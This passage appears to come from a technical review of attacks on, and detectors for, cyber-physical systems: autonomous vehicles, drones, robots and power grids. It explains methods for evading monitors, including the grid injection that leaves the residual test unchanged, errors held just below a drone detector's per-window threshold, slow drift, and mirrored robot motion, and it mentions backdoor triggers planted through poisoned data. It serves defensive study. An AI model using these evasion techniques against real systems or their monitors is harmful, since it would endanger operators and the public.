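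The remaining assumption is harder to protect. A compromised lidar unit can put a false timestamp on a message and authenticate the message with its own valid key. Shahriar and colleagues recommend signed timestamps from a hardware clock, sequence numbers that can only increase, and a comparison of several time sources. These measures help if the compromised software cannot control the hardware that applies the timestamp. *State of the Time* (2025), a review of clock security covering quartz crystals, software clocks and synchronization protocols, concludes that existing research does too little about attacks on physical timing components and about privileged software that alters the system's time.

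Authenticated time would therefore have stopped the clock takeover, and authenticated publishers would have stopped the simulated crash, but neither would have stopped a sensor unit that sends false data or an accidental delay. Engineers can add both forms of authentication without cross-layer analysis, but they need that analysis to decide how closely the timestamps must agree. The 0.1-second tolerance is a middleware setting, and only tests of the trained detector show that a delay of that length can ruin its output.

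### Competition for the processor

Data can also become old inside the car's own computer. Several programs usually share its processor, memory and data paths, and a heavy load from one can slow another. *Chronos* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2021) presented this as a way to attack autonomous systems. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), the experiments made drones and autonomous vehicles lose control by running a program that had no special privileges and exploited no software flaw. Permission checks and code signatures therefore had no reason to reject it. The attack broke the assumption that an unimportant program cannot affect the timing of an important one.

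A simple controller shows why lateness alone can be dangerous. Let x be the drone's tilt error, as in the earlier example. At each cycle, the controller measures the error and removes 1.2 times that amount, which overshoots slightly, so that

next error = x − 1.2x = −0.2x.

The error shrinks by four fifths at every cycle. If each command arrives one full cycle late, the controller subtracts 1.2 times the previous error instead:

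next error = x − 1.2 × previous error.

Now the drone swings from side to side, and the swings grow by about 10 per cent per cycle, reaching roughly ten times their original size after 25 cycles. Every measurement is accurate and the controller applies its formula correctly. In this example, the error dies away if the command arrives less than 83 per cent of a cycle late. Bulusu makes the general point that engineers can prove a controller stable at its intended sampling rate, but an overrunning task can then push the delay past the point where the proof applies.

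After Chronos, Li, Wang and colleagues examined how such delays get past robots' existing checks. *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference* (2024) analysed 241 timing bugs in popular open-source software for robots and driverless cars.

| Cause | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Developers left out a timing rule or only assumed one | 23.9% |
| The rule was incomplete | 34.2% |
| The rule was complete, but the system did not enforce it | 41.8% |

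The timestamp check in ORB-SLAM2, a program that works out a vehicle's position, is an example of an incomplete rule. The program collects motion-sensor readings between two camera images and checks that each reading's timestamp falls between those of the images, but it does not check how many readings there are. If the sensor makes 200 readings a second and the camera takes 20 images a second, each interval should contain ten readings. If only four arrive, all four pass, and the program calculates the movement from incomplete data.

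Li and colleagues also found that slowing the system as much as possible often did no physical harm, because long delays triggered built-in safety responses such as setting the speed to zero. Most robot software also filtered out an occasional late result. Delays caused harm only when they were long enough to matter, too short to trigger the safety response, and repeated over consecutive cycles. Clustered errors did more damage than scattered ones, as they do when a detector misses a stopped car.

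The researchers built a tool called TimeTrap to find such delays. They tested it on six autonomous systems connected to simulators and on two physical machines, a robot arm and a small wheeled robot, and caused significant deviations from the intended control. The DejaVu tests, by contrast, used networked computers, recorded data and a simulated car. The safety responses defeated the crudest attacks but did not identify the cause.

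Keeping each program within its resource limits may not protect the others. *Butterfly Attack* (2019) describes a compromised task that obeys its limits and still destabilizes a physical process that another task controls. The attack exploits timing anomalies, in which a small change in one task's behaviour has a disproportionate and counter-intuitive effect on when others run.

*Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* presents a recent defence against a related problem on a single processor core. An attacker who controls a low-priority task works out the controller's regular schedule, then alters the controller's command in shared memory during the short interval between the controller writing it and the system sending it. The defence, SecureRT, moves the controller's start times so that untrusted tasks seldom run in that interval.

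The delays that SecureRT adds must not themselves destabilize the machine. It therefore calculates how late a task can start and still meet its deadline, and how much delay the controller can tolerate before its performance falls below a set level. It then looks for a sequence of delays that satisfies both conditions. This local defence uses cross-layer analysis, because the schedule depends on a model of the physical process.

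SecureRT starts moving the controller only after a residual test raises an alarm, so a false command that agrees with the physical model would not activate it. It also assumes that the attacker cannot interfere with the scheduler and that all tasks share one core, but the interference that Li and colleagues studied arises when programs on several cores compete for shared resources. *Data-flow Availability* (Li and Zhang, 2024) instead enforces time limits on data as they pass between programs, which addresses staleness directly.

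A learning component can itself cause the delay. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a detector that lists objects one at a time until it produces an end marker. Altered images kept the detector from finishing and raised its processing time from about 0.1 seconds to 3. At 40 mph, a car travels about 54 metres in 3 seconds. The simulated car compensated for old data by assuming that other vehicles had kept a constant speed. That assumption is reasonable over a tenth of a second but poor over three seconds if the car ahead has braked. The paper found a threat to both the attacked car and other traffic, although its simulation had emergency collision avoidance switched off in the other vehicles.

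### Firmware and control parameters

A device can run exactly the code its manufacturer signed and still behave dangerously if that code implements the physics wrongly or accepts a setting that does not suit the machine. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies such faults in drones and calls them control-semantic bugs, which are errors where the program implements the engineers' control model incorrectly or incompletely.

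Their tool, MAYDAY, works backwards from an accident. It looks for the point where the drone's motion departed from the control model, then for the program variable that went wrong, and finally for the faulty section of code. A drone's ordinary flight log does not allow this because, as Kim and colleagues explain, it records the vehicle's state and major events but not what the control program executed. The damage may also appear long after the faulty instruction ran. By then, the log shows a drone struggling to stay level but not the cause.

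A signature check would pass in these cases because the code is authentic, but it is wrong to assume that authentic code controls the vehicle correctly. The investigation begins with an accident, so the physical effect is not in doubt, but this design cannot show how often such bugs cause accidents. Kim and colleagues also found that four recently patched bugs remained vulnerable, and reported them to the developers of ArduPilot, an open-source control program.

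*Cyber-Physical Inconsistency Vulnerability Identification for Safety Checks* (2020) provides stronger evidence that a safety check can wrongly pass. Choi, Kate and colleagues searched four control programs, covering eight vehicles, for physically unsafe conditions that the software's safety checks accept, and found ten vulnerabilities. Their method reports a vulnerability only when it can generate an exploit, so none of the ten was a false alarm.

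Suppose the controller from the timing example removes k times the error at each cycle. If its commands arrive on time, the error dies away for any k between 0 and 2. With k at 2.1, each error is 1.1 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. A check that accepts values up to 3 would allow this setting, but an engineer could find the mistake by studying the control layer alone. If every command arrives one cycle late, the safe range shrinks to between 0 and 1. A check that accepts values up to 1.5 is therefore safe when commands arrive on time but unsafe when a busy processor delays them by a cycle. Testing the control program by itself would not reveal the problem. The example repeats the joint-acceptance argument, with a parameter limit and a timing limit in place of the two distance checks.

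Calibration values raise the same problem in industrial robots. Suppose someone changes the stored zero position of a robot arm's joint by half a degree. The controller measures no error because the commanded and measured angles both use the false zero position. By geometry, the tool at the end of a 1-metre arm is then about 9 millimetres from where it should be. The code's signature remains valid if it does not cover the calibration table, and the arm exceeds no speed or force limit until the tool touches something. An external camera or a mechanical reference point would reveal the error. The harm depends on the task, since 9 millimetres may not matter when the robot stacks boxes but would ruin a weld.

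Newer forensic tools let investigators examine more. Georgia Tech describes one, FIRA, that reconstructs drone crashes without access to the source code and tests whether poisoned training data introduced a hidden trigger into a drone's model. In trials on several kinds of drone, it identified the causes of failures and distinguished cyberattacks from mechanical and environmental problems. Investigators use such tools after a crash, so the findings may help prevent later crashes but not that one.

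### Memory faults in a model's weights

A trained model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which the computer loads into memory. A hardware fault, or an attacker who can induce one, may flip a single bit of a weight after loading. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, a weight of 0.5 changes by about 0.00000006 if the least significant bit flips, but becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if the highest bit of the exponent flips. Many models in vehicles and robots store weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save memory. In that format, flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123, which is a large error but still within the normal range of values.

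A signature check at start-up would pass, because the stored file was correct when the computer read it. Input checks would also pass, because the images are genuine. The fault breaks the assumption that memory keeps what the software wrote to it. An output check might catch the 32-bit case, where one enormous number would probably make the results meaningless, but it could miss a subtler change that affects only certain scenes.

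The physical consequences of this route are inferred. The *Cascade* experiment described earlier used a memory fault, but the fault altered a request to a guardrail rather than a model's weights, and the system's output was text. In a car, the altered model's errors would still have to get past the tracker, planner and brakes, which absorbed many errors in the stop-sign experiments. A persistent fault would be harder to absorb because it would affect every frame in the same way.

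The remedies are local and well established. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and a program can periodically recalculate a checksum of the weights and compare it with the original checksum. With a check every ten seconds, the car could travel up to 180 metres at 40 mph on altered weights, so the right interval depends on how quickly an error can become dangerous.

### Missing checks and badly chosen limits

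Each of these faults can pass the usual local checks, but in most cases a stricter check in a single layer would catch it. An engineer needs information from another part of the system to set that check's limit.

| Fault | Stricter local check | Fact needed to set its limit |
|---|---|---|
| False reference clock | Authenticated time messages and a limit on travel time | The misalignment that the trained detector can tolerate |
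| Dishonest sensor unit | Comparison of image and lidar content, as in Aion | How fast nearby objects move |
| Slow or missing data | A count of readings and a maximum age | How much delay the controller can tolerate |
| Unsafe control parameter | A narrower permitted range | The longest delay before a command takes effect |
| Altered weights | Repeated checksums | How long the car can safely run on a faulty model |

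Local checks can catch most of these faults. The clearest exception is a unit that falsely shifts all the sensor streams together, because the streams still agree with each other and only an outside reference, such as wheel speed, can reveal the error. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that teams working separately are likely to choose the wrong limits. In the bug study by Li and colleagues, more than a third of the faults came from timing rules that developers had written but left incomplete.

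## What a detector that reads one layer can see

A detector that reads one layer can miss an attack because its test does not use evidence in the data, or because the data contain no evidence. A better test on the same data solves only the first problem, so the case for reading several layers together is much stronger if the evidence is usually absent.

A detector raises an alarm for some sets of readings and not for others. If every set of readings is exactly as likely during an attack as in normal operation, any detector's recall must equal its false-alarm rate. A detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate then flags 5 per cent of attacks, and retraining cannot raise its recall above its false-alarm rate. However, a detector whose recall is no higher than its false-alarm rate may be using the wrong test, so its failure does not prove that the readings are equally likely in both cases.

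Power grids are a good place to look for the difference, because the mathematics of their standard detector is simple.

### State estimation and the residual test

A grid's meters are slightly inaccurate and do not measure everything its operators need to know. The control centre therefore calculates the most likely condition of the grid from all the readings together, which engineers call state estimation. Operators use the result to judge, for example, whether the grid could cope with the loss of a generator. The usual simplified model is

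z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state, e is the list of meter errors, and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. In a real grid, x usually consists of voltage angles, which describe the relative timing of the alternating voltage at different points. H depends on the layout and electrical properties of the lines.

Suppose two lines carry power into a junction and a third carries all of it away. The state is the pair of incoming flows, x₁ and x₂, and three meters read x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The rows of H are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the true flows are 10 and 5 megawatts, accurate meters read 10, 5 and 15.

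The estimator chooses the state x̂ that makes the squared differences between the actual and predicted readings as small as possible in total. The residual is z − Hx̂. If someone changes the first reading to 13, the best fit is x̂ = (12, 4), which predicts readings of 12, 4 and 16. The residual is

(13, 5, 15) − (12, 4, 16) = (1, 1, −1).

The residual would be the same if the second meter read 3 too high or the third read 3 too low, so it shows that a meter is wrong but not which one. This is because three meters and two unknowns allow only one check, whether the first two readings add up to the third. In general, m meters and n unknowns allow m − n checks.

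The detector divides each squared residual by the variance of the meter's error and adds up the results. With one check and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm when the total exceeds 3.84. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of half a megawatt, the false reading of 13 triggers an alarm about 93 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is a full megawatt, it triggers one only 41 per cent of the time, so more accurate meters would prevent many of the misses. According to *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, this chi-squared test is the most widely deployed detector of its kind in grid operations.

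### Injections that leave the residual unchanged

Now suppose the attacker raises both the first and third readings by 3, so that the meters report 13, 5 and 18. The state (13, 5) fits these readings exactly, so the residual is zero even though the estimate of the first flow is wrong by 3 megawatts.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result, which they had first published in 2009. The estimator calculates

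x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. Let c be the error that the attacker wants to introduce into the estimate, and let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The terms containing c cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack. In the example, c is (3, 0) and a is (3, 0, 3). A lower threshold or a more accurate meter would not help detect the attack.

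The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can alter the right readings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard. H depends on the grid's configuration, which changes often because of maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside protected substations. Experienced operators may also notice that an estimate looks odd.

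However, an attacker may need only a few meters. Liu and colleagues prove that access to more than m − n meters is always enough to introduce some error, which in the example means any two of the three. In a simulated grid with 300 buses (junctions where lines, generators and customers connect), an attacker needed only ten of 1,122 meters in most cases to introduce a specific error in one state variable. Few were needed because each reading depends on only a few nearby parts of the grid.

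The linear model is also an approximation. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) applied injections designed for the linear model to a more realistic nonlinear estimator. The estimator's residual test stopped flagging them only when the attacker knew between half and all of the grid's layout. In a separate test on the linear model, attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect because they made large, inconsistent changes. However, an attacker with the full nonlinear model can choose a false but physically possible state and supply the readings it would produce, which leaves the residual unchanged, as in the linear case.

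If the grid company adds a second meter to the first line and the attacker cannot alter it, any false change to x₁ produces a residual. The attacker could still falsify x₂ by changing the second and third readings together, so the new meter protects only the flow it measures.

### Network data from recorded grid traffic

Hoque and colleagues also tested a detector on network data alone. They used recorded traffic in IEC 60870-5-104, a protocol for exchanging readings and commands between control centres and substations, and divided it into 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of which contained attacks. The detector used only the traffic's structure and timing, such as which devices communicated, how often and with what types of message. It had a false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent.

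| Attack | What the attack disturbs | Attacked windows | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report blocking | Pattern of messages | 65 | 98% |
| Replay | Pattern of messages | 105 | 87% |
| Man-in-the-middle | Values in messages | 207 | 35% |
| Masquerade | Values in messages | 148 | 32% |
| Value change | Values in messages | 112 | 11% |

Overall recall was about 45 per cent, but it differed between the two groups. The false-alarm rate amounts to about six alarms in an eight-hour shift, which Hoque and colleagues consider too many for a working control room. The recall figures may also be somewhat too high, since scores fell in another of their experiments when all the test data came later than the training data.

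The researchers conclude that a better model could not close this gap, because manipulated values are in the body of a message and the detector reads only headers. They also looked for unusual sequences of commands. None of the attacks used a new type of command, and only the man-in-the-middle attack produced sequences that looked more unusual than those in normal traffic.

The argument holds for the values themselves but not for the whole network layer. Recall for man-in-the-middle and masquerade attacks was more than ten times what chance would give, so these attacks must have left indirect traces in the headers. A network monitor could also decode unencrypted messages and read the values. But to decide whether a reading of 13 megawatts was false, it would need the other meters' readings or the normal range for that line. It would then be doing the same work as a physical detector, from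 a different place in the system.

### Three views of a simulated grid

Hoque and colleagues compared network and physical data directly by simulating three classes of attack on a 14-bus grid. A structural attack disturbed the network traffic but left the measurements consistent. A naive value attack changed measurements while ignoring the grid's layout. The third, a stealthy injection, had the form a = Hc. They trained the same kind of detector on network features, on the residual and on both, and set each threshold for a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

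| Data the detector reads | Recall, structural attack | Recall, naive value attack | Recall, stealthy injection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network features | 100% | 6% | 6% | 5.9% |
| Residual | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6.2% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% | 6.2% |

Each single-layer detector caught one class of attack almost perfectly, but its recall of 6 or 7 per cent on the other two was about what chance would produce at these false-alarm rates. A detector that read both kinds of data caught both of the simpler classes but was no better at detecting the stealthy injection.

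Much of this pattern follows from the simulation's setup. The network features were artificial, and only the structural attack altered them. A real attacker has to reach the meters or their messages and may leave traces in doing so, as the man-in-the-middle attacks did in the recorded traffic. The table shows that reading two layers is not enough when neither contains a trace of the attack, but it cannot show how often that happens.

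The physical detector in the table also read only the residual, which the proof had shown to be unchanged. The residual measures only how much the meters disagree and leaves out the estimated state. In another test on the same grid, Hoque and colleagues gave a classifier the raw measurements, and it scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. The measurements therefore contained evidence of the injections, which were consistent with the grid's physics but unusual.

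This evidence was unreliable against an attacker who searched for injections that the classifier would accept, and the score fell to 0.33. In a harder version of the test, where some lines had no meters, the same kind of search reduced recall to 26 per cent. Training on such attacks raised recall to 53 per cent.

### Other tests on the same measurements

In the three-meter example, a physical detector could also compare the readings with the usual ratio between the flows and with earlier readings. Suppose the weather drives demand on both lines, so the first flow is usually about twice the second. Readings of 13, 5 and 18 agree with each other but break this pattern. If the first flow was 10 a moment ago, the jump to 13 is suspicious too.

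Hoque and colleagues compared three tests that use these clues to different degrees, all on the output of a nonlinear estimator:

- **The snapshot test** is the residual test, applied to one set of readings at a time.
- **The temporal test** predicts the next estimate from the recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. An attacker can evade it by introducing the error so slowly that the trend adjusts to it.
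- **The manifold test** learns which combinations of states occur in normal operation and measures how far the current estimate is from them. On the 14-bus grid, six dimensions were enough to describe normal variation in 27 state variables. The distance depends on the size of the false change, however slowly it arrives.

On the 14-bus grid, the snapshot test flagged none of the attacks that made one voltage angle wrong by 4 degrees, as expected from the algebra. Its statistic averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack. The other two tests were run on injections that grew steadily at different rates, with 50 attacked runs at each rate.

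| Growth of the false angle per step | 14-bus, temporal | 14-bus, manifold | 118-bus, temporal | 118-bus, manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

On the smaller grid, the manifold test caught every attack, including those the snapshot test had missed, with a false-alarm rate of 5.3 per cent. It used no data from another layer. On the 118-bus grid, it caught only 48 per cent of the slowest attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1 per cent. The temporal test caught 14 per cent of them, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7 per cent. The two tests together caught 40 per cent, fewer than the manifold test alone.

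The cause of the weaker result is uncertain. On the 14-bus grid, a single estimate stood out once the false angle reached about 0.36 degrees, and the slowest attack reached 0.46 degrees before the run ended. Hoque and colleagues did not measure that threshold for the larger grid. Each run there had 40 steps, so the slowest attack changed the angle by at most 0.8 degrees. If it had continued, the manifold test should have become more likely to detect it, because the estimates would have moved further from normal. An attacker who settles for a small error might still never be detected.

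A more capable attacker could also imitate the normal pattern. In the three-meter example, that means reporting flows of 13 and 6.5, which keep the usual ratio. The attacker must then alter all three meters instead of two and report a second false flow. On the 14-bus grid, when a single state variable was falsely changed, an average of 88 per cent of the change fell outside the normal pattern. Hiding it would require coordinated changes to many other state variables. Hoque and colleagues did not test such an attacker, and they simulated the demand for power. Real seasonal demand would probably make normal operation more varied and attacks easier to hide.

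The paper concludes that "detectability is set by the observable, not the model". That is accurate only if "the observable" means the quantity a test calculates, because all three tests used readings from the same meters, yet their recall for the slowest attack on the 14-bus grid ranged from zero to 100 per cent. The result supports improving physical detectors more strongly than it supports adding data from other layers.

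*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found something similar with TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model. A detector built on TimesFM caught attacks designed to evade a detector based on a model of the physical system. An attacker who had to evade only the detector based on the physical model could shift the system's state by 0.637 on the study's scale, but having to evade both detectors reduced that to 0.007.

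*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) separates weak tests from missing measurements more directly, using industrial data from 17 sensors on a hydraulic test rig. Its detector flagged 82.8 per cent of random changes to one sensor. The paper also considered attackers who controlled one to four sensors and wanted to mislead software that assessed the condition of a part such as the pump. In 64.7 per cent of the combinations of sensors and parts, a small, coordinated change could alter the assessment with almost no effect on the detector.

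That detector reduced 85 features of the data to eight numbers. A version that kept all 85 had no such blind spots, so the weakness came from the detector. In a separate dataset on crop yields, adding information solved the problem. Six of the 31 possible combinations of data sources allowed a harmful change to stay hidden. An independent check on fertilizer use reduced the six to two, and a further check on acreage eliminated those.

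A detector with no exact blind spots can still miss attacks. Chebolu and colleagues also tested two trained detectors of this kind and found successful attacks in 24 to 39 of the 128 cases they examined in each trial. Some harmful changes affected the detectors too little to trigger an alarm.

### Control-based detectors in robotic vehicles

Drones and small ground robots use a related residual test, which predicts the vehicle's movement from its control commands. The detector adds up the prediction error over a few seconds, compares the total with a fixed threshold and starts again from zero.

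*Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) assumed that malicious code had already entered a vehicle's control software and could falsify sensor readings. The code kept the error just below the detection threshold in every time window, whereas the detectors' designers had expected an attack to cause a large error within a few seconds. With two detectors running, simulated and real vehicles ended up 8 to 11 metres off course on missions of 36 to 50 metres. In simulated missions of 5 kilometres, the deviation exceeded 100 metres.

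The thresholds were wide. One detector on the test drone allowed an accumulated error of up to 60 degrees over two seconds. When Dash and colleagues simulated another drone's tighter limit of 5.6 degrees, the deviation fell to 4 metres. They warn that limits this tight may cause more false alarms in wind or during manoeuvres.

A detector can also carry error over from one window to the next. Suppose the alarm threshold is 10 in each window, normal flight produces an error of about 4, and the attacker holds it at 9. A detector that resets after each window never raises an alarm. If it instead adds up the excess over 5, the total grows by 4 per window and passes a threshold of 20 in the sixth. The attacker can still avoid detection by keeping the error at 5, but can then add only about 1 to the normal error instead of nearly 6.

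Later work adopted cumulative tests of this kind. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) note in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* that such tests catch stealthy attacks, but only after a delay. Their system therefore keeps a record of the vehicle's movements that goes back to before the attack began. After an alarm, it works out which sensors are unreliable and replaces their readings with estimates based on that record. Under stealthy attack, every mission finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. This does not fully answer the 2019 study, because the later work covers outside interference with the sensors but excludes malicious code in the vehicle.

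Slow attacks remain difficult to detect. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) observes that residual detectors on drones respond well to sudden false readings but can go a long time without raising an alarm while a sensor drifts. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a drone's controller on the recent history of its sensors instead of relying on an alarm. The drone drifted less under gradually increasing GPS errors than it did with two earlier methods.

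### Mathematical limits and detector limits

A mathematical limit always applies to particular data and a particular attacker. The misses described above fall into these groups:

| Missed attack | Source of the limit | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False value, when the detector reads only message headers | Mathematical, except for indirect traces | The content of the message |
| Injection a = Hc, when the detector reads only the residual | Mathematical | The estimated state, or a meter the attacker cannot alter |
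| Slow injection, against the temporal test | The detector | Distance from normal combinations of states |
| Slowest injection on the 118-bus grid, against the manifold test | Not established | Possibly a longer observation |
| Small, sustained error in a drone | The detector's threshold and reset | A cumulative test |

Some attacks defeat every test on the data a controller receives. In *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation*, Ueda and Kwon (2024) demonstrated one on a physical two-wheeled robot controlled over a network. They assumed that the attacker could alter both the commands going to the robot and the position reports coming back. If the attacker reverses every turn and mirrors the reported position, the robot goes right while the controller receives exactly the data it would receive if the robot were going left. The equations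 of motion permit both paths, so a detector that reads only this data cannot tell them apart, even with a longer record or a trained model.

The proposed remedy is an additional signal that the robot calculates from its true state, using a formula whose result changes when an attacker mirrors or rescales the movement. It works until the attacker learns to forge that signal too. A camera on the wall would serve the same purpose if the attacker could not access it. Either way, the defender needs information that the attacker does not control, which may come from the same layer or another.

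The physical process also determines how much damage an undetected attacker can do. *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues, 2021) restates a result for linear systems that use a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a state from noisy readings over time. Under this result, an attacker can make the estimation error grow without limit while keeping the alarm rate low only if the system is unstable and the attacker controls every sensor that responds to an unstable movement.

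A version with single numbers shows why stability matters. Suppose the attacker can add at most 1 unit of error per step without causing an alarm, and the system's own dynamics multiply the existing error by a, so that

next error = a × error + 1.

In a stable system with a = 0.5, the error never exceeds 2, however long the attack lasts. In an unstable system with a = 1.1, it reaches about 98 after 25 steps. The same detector and threshold may therefore be adequate for a slow heating process but dangerous for a machine that has to balance.

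## Whether combining data from several layers improves detection

A plant that monitors its network and its physical process separately already catches whatever either monitor can detect. Merging the data is worth the effort only if it also reveals attacks that both monitors miss, or catches the same attacks with fewer false alarms. A fair test therefore compares the combined detector with two good single-layer detectors running side by side. Most published experiments use a weaker comparison, usually a network detector alone.

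### Three ways to combine data

Suppose an attacker is altering the level readings that a water tank's sensor sends to the pump controller. The altered messages arrive slightly late, and the pump runs slightly longer than usual. Either sign could have an innocent cause, such as a busy network or a worn pump.

An engineer turns each sign into a score that averages 0 in normal operation and 2 during the attack, with a standard deviation of 1. The two scores follow the normal distribution and vary independently. The engineer can raise an alarm on one score, on either score, or on the combined score

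(network score + physical score) / √2.

In normal operation the combined score also averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but during the attack it averages 2.83. The thresholds in the table give each method a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| What triggers the alarm | Recall if the attack affects both scores | Recall if it affects only the physical score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical score alone | 37% | 37% |
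| Either score, each with its own threshold | 49% | 29% |
| Combined score | 69% | 18% |

The combined score catches many attacks in which neither score alone is high enough to trigger an alarm, provided both layers contain evidence of the attack. If only one layer does, the other adds only noise, and the combined score does worse than the physical score alone. The gain also shrinks if the scores tend to rise together in normal operation, as when a busy plant has both heavy traffic and long pump runs.

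Early combination puts the measurements from all layers into one list and trains a single classifier on it. With enough examples of attacks, the classifier can learn to ignore an uninformative layer. It can also learn to detect contradictions between layers, such as a pump that keeps running after a stop command, even when each measurement is normal on its own.

An ensemble keeps a separate detector for each layer and combines their decisions or scores, as in the table. Each detector can run at its own speed and keep working if another loses its data. However, an ensemble that receives only scores lacks the detail needed to detect that the pump is running despite the stop command.

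Event reasoning applies rules to the type, place and timing of alarms. Müller, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *CyPhERS*, describe a system that forecasts each measurement separately and records whether the actual value is too high, too low or missing. It then compares the pattern of alarms with rules such as these:

| Alarms at about the same time | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Tank levels only | Physical fault |
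| One controller's traffic, including contact with an unknown device | Scan for weaknesses |
| Traffic of two connected controllers, including contact with an unknown device | Man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone relays and may alter their messages |
| The same traffic alarms, plus a tank that is too full or too empty | Man-in-the-middle attack that is affecting the process |

On recordings from a water-distribution testbed, the system raised alarms about man-in-the-middle attacks before the tank levels changed. A single plant-wide alarm based on the same data would have been just as early, but operators could not have known from it whether to look for an intruder or a broken pump.

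The rules worked partly because the attacker in the testbed used an extra computer that had never appeared on the network. A compromised controller that made only its usual connections would not leave this trace, so the published rules would attribute the resulting alarms to a device failure.

### Comparisons from 2021 to 2024

Studies from this period provide the historical case for combined detectors. Most report F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of alarms that are real:

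F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test data. In the earlier fleet example, with 10 attacks in 10,000 approaches, a detector with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.15. If half the approaches were attacks, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.94. Attacks are usually far more common in test recordings than in a working plant, so F1 is more useful for comparing detectors on the same data than for predicting how they would perform in a control room.

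In *Multi-Source Data Fusion for Cyberattack Detection in Power Systems*, Sahu, Mao and colleagues (2021) simulated a 2,000-bus grid and its communication network. A man-in-the-middle attacker altered commands to substations and, in some runs, the measurements coming back. The researchers trained six kinds of classifier on network data alone, physical data alone, and both combined.

| Classifier | F1, network | F1, physical | F1, combined |
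|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Bernoulli naive Bayes | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The paper's main finding is that combined data raised F1 by 15 to 20 per cent over network data alone. But physical data alone did at least as well as the combination for all six classifiers, so the improvement came from the physical data rather than the combination. Sahu and colleagues point out that they selected measurements only from the affected substations, which narrowed the physical detector's search. They expect its accuracy to fall if it has to search measurements from the whole grid.

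The result was different when an algorithm sorted unlabelled records into groups. Groups formed from the combined data scored above 0.8 for agreement with the true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Physical data alone scored about 0, and network data alone scored nearly as high as the combined data.

The same study tested an ensemble of one network classifier and one physical classifier, with only a third of the records labelled. The ensemble did better than a single classifier trained on the labelled records for four of the seven classifier types, but worse for the other three, which included the two most accurate.

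Müller, Ziras and Heussen (2022), in *Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems*, criticised this study and several others for test leakage, which occurs when the training data contain information about the test cases that a detector in use would not have. Each second of an attack looks much like the next, so if some seconds are used for training and others for testing, the classifier only has to recognise an attack it has already seen. Müller and colleagues therefore did not split any attack or fault between the training and test data, and reserved the last two of each class for testing.

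The data came from the same water-distribution testbed as the CyPhERS recordings. The testbed has eight tanks, and the recordings contain 20 attacks and nine physical faults. Four classifiers had macro-F1 scores between 0.59 and 0.61 on network data and between 0.63 and 0.88 on combined data, an average gain of 15.5 percentage points. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score of each class, so rare attacks count as much as normal operation.

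Some of this gain is based on very little evidence. Three of the four classifiers reached a perfect score for scanning attacks, but the test data contained only two seconds of scanning. The average gain was about 12 points for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a device with messages, and man-in-the-middle attacks. The study also had no detector that used physical data alone. This is a serious gap given the result from the simulated grid, because physical data alone might have produced the whole improvement in detecting attacks that affected the process.

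Berge and Li (2024), in *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning*, included all three versions. They used nearly four hours of data from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore and found higher recall with combined data. Recall rose further when they added synthetic attack examples to the training set. They left these examples out of the single-layer baselines, where the technique had caused overfitting, so the final comparison doesn't separate the effect of combining data from the effect of different training. The paper shows recall across models in histograms but doesn't give the matching false-alarm rates. Berge and Li describe the work as a preliminary proof of concept.

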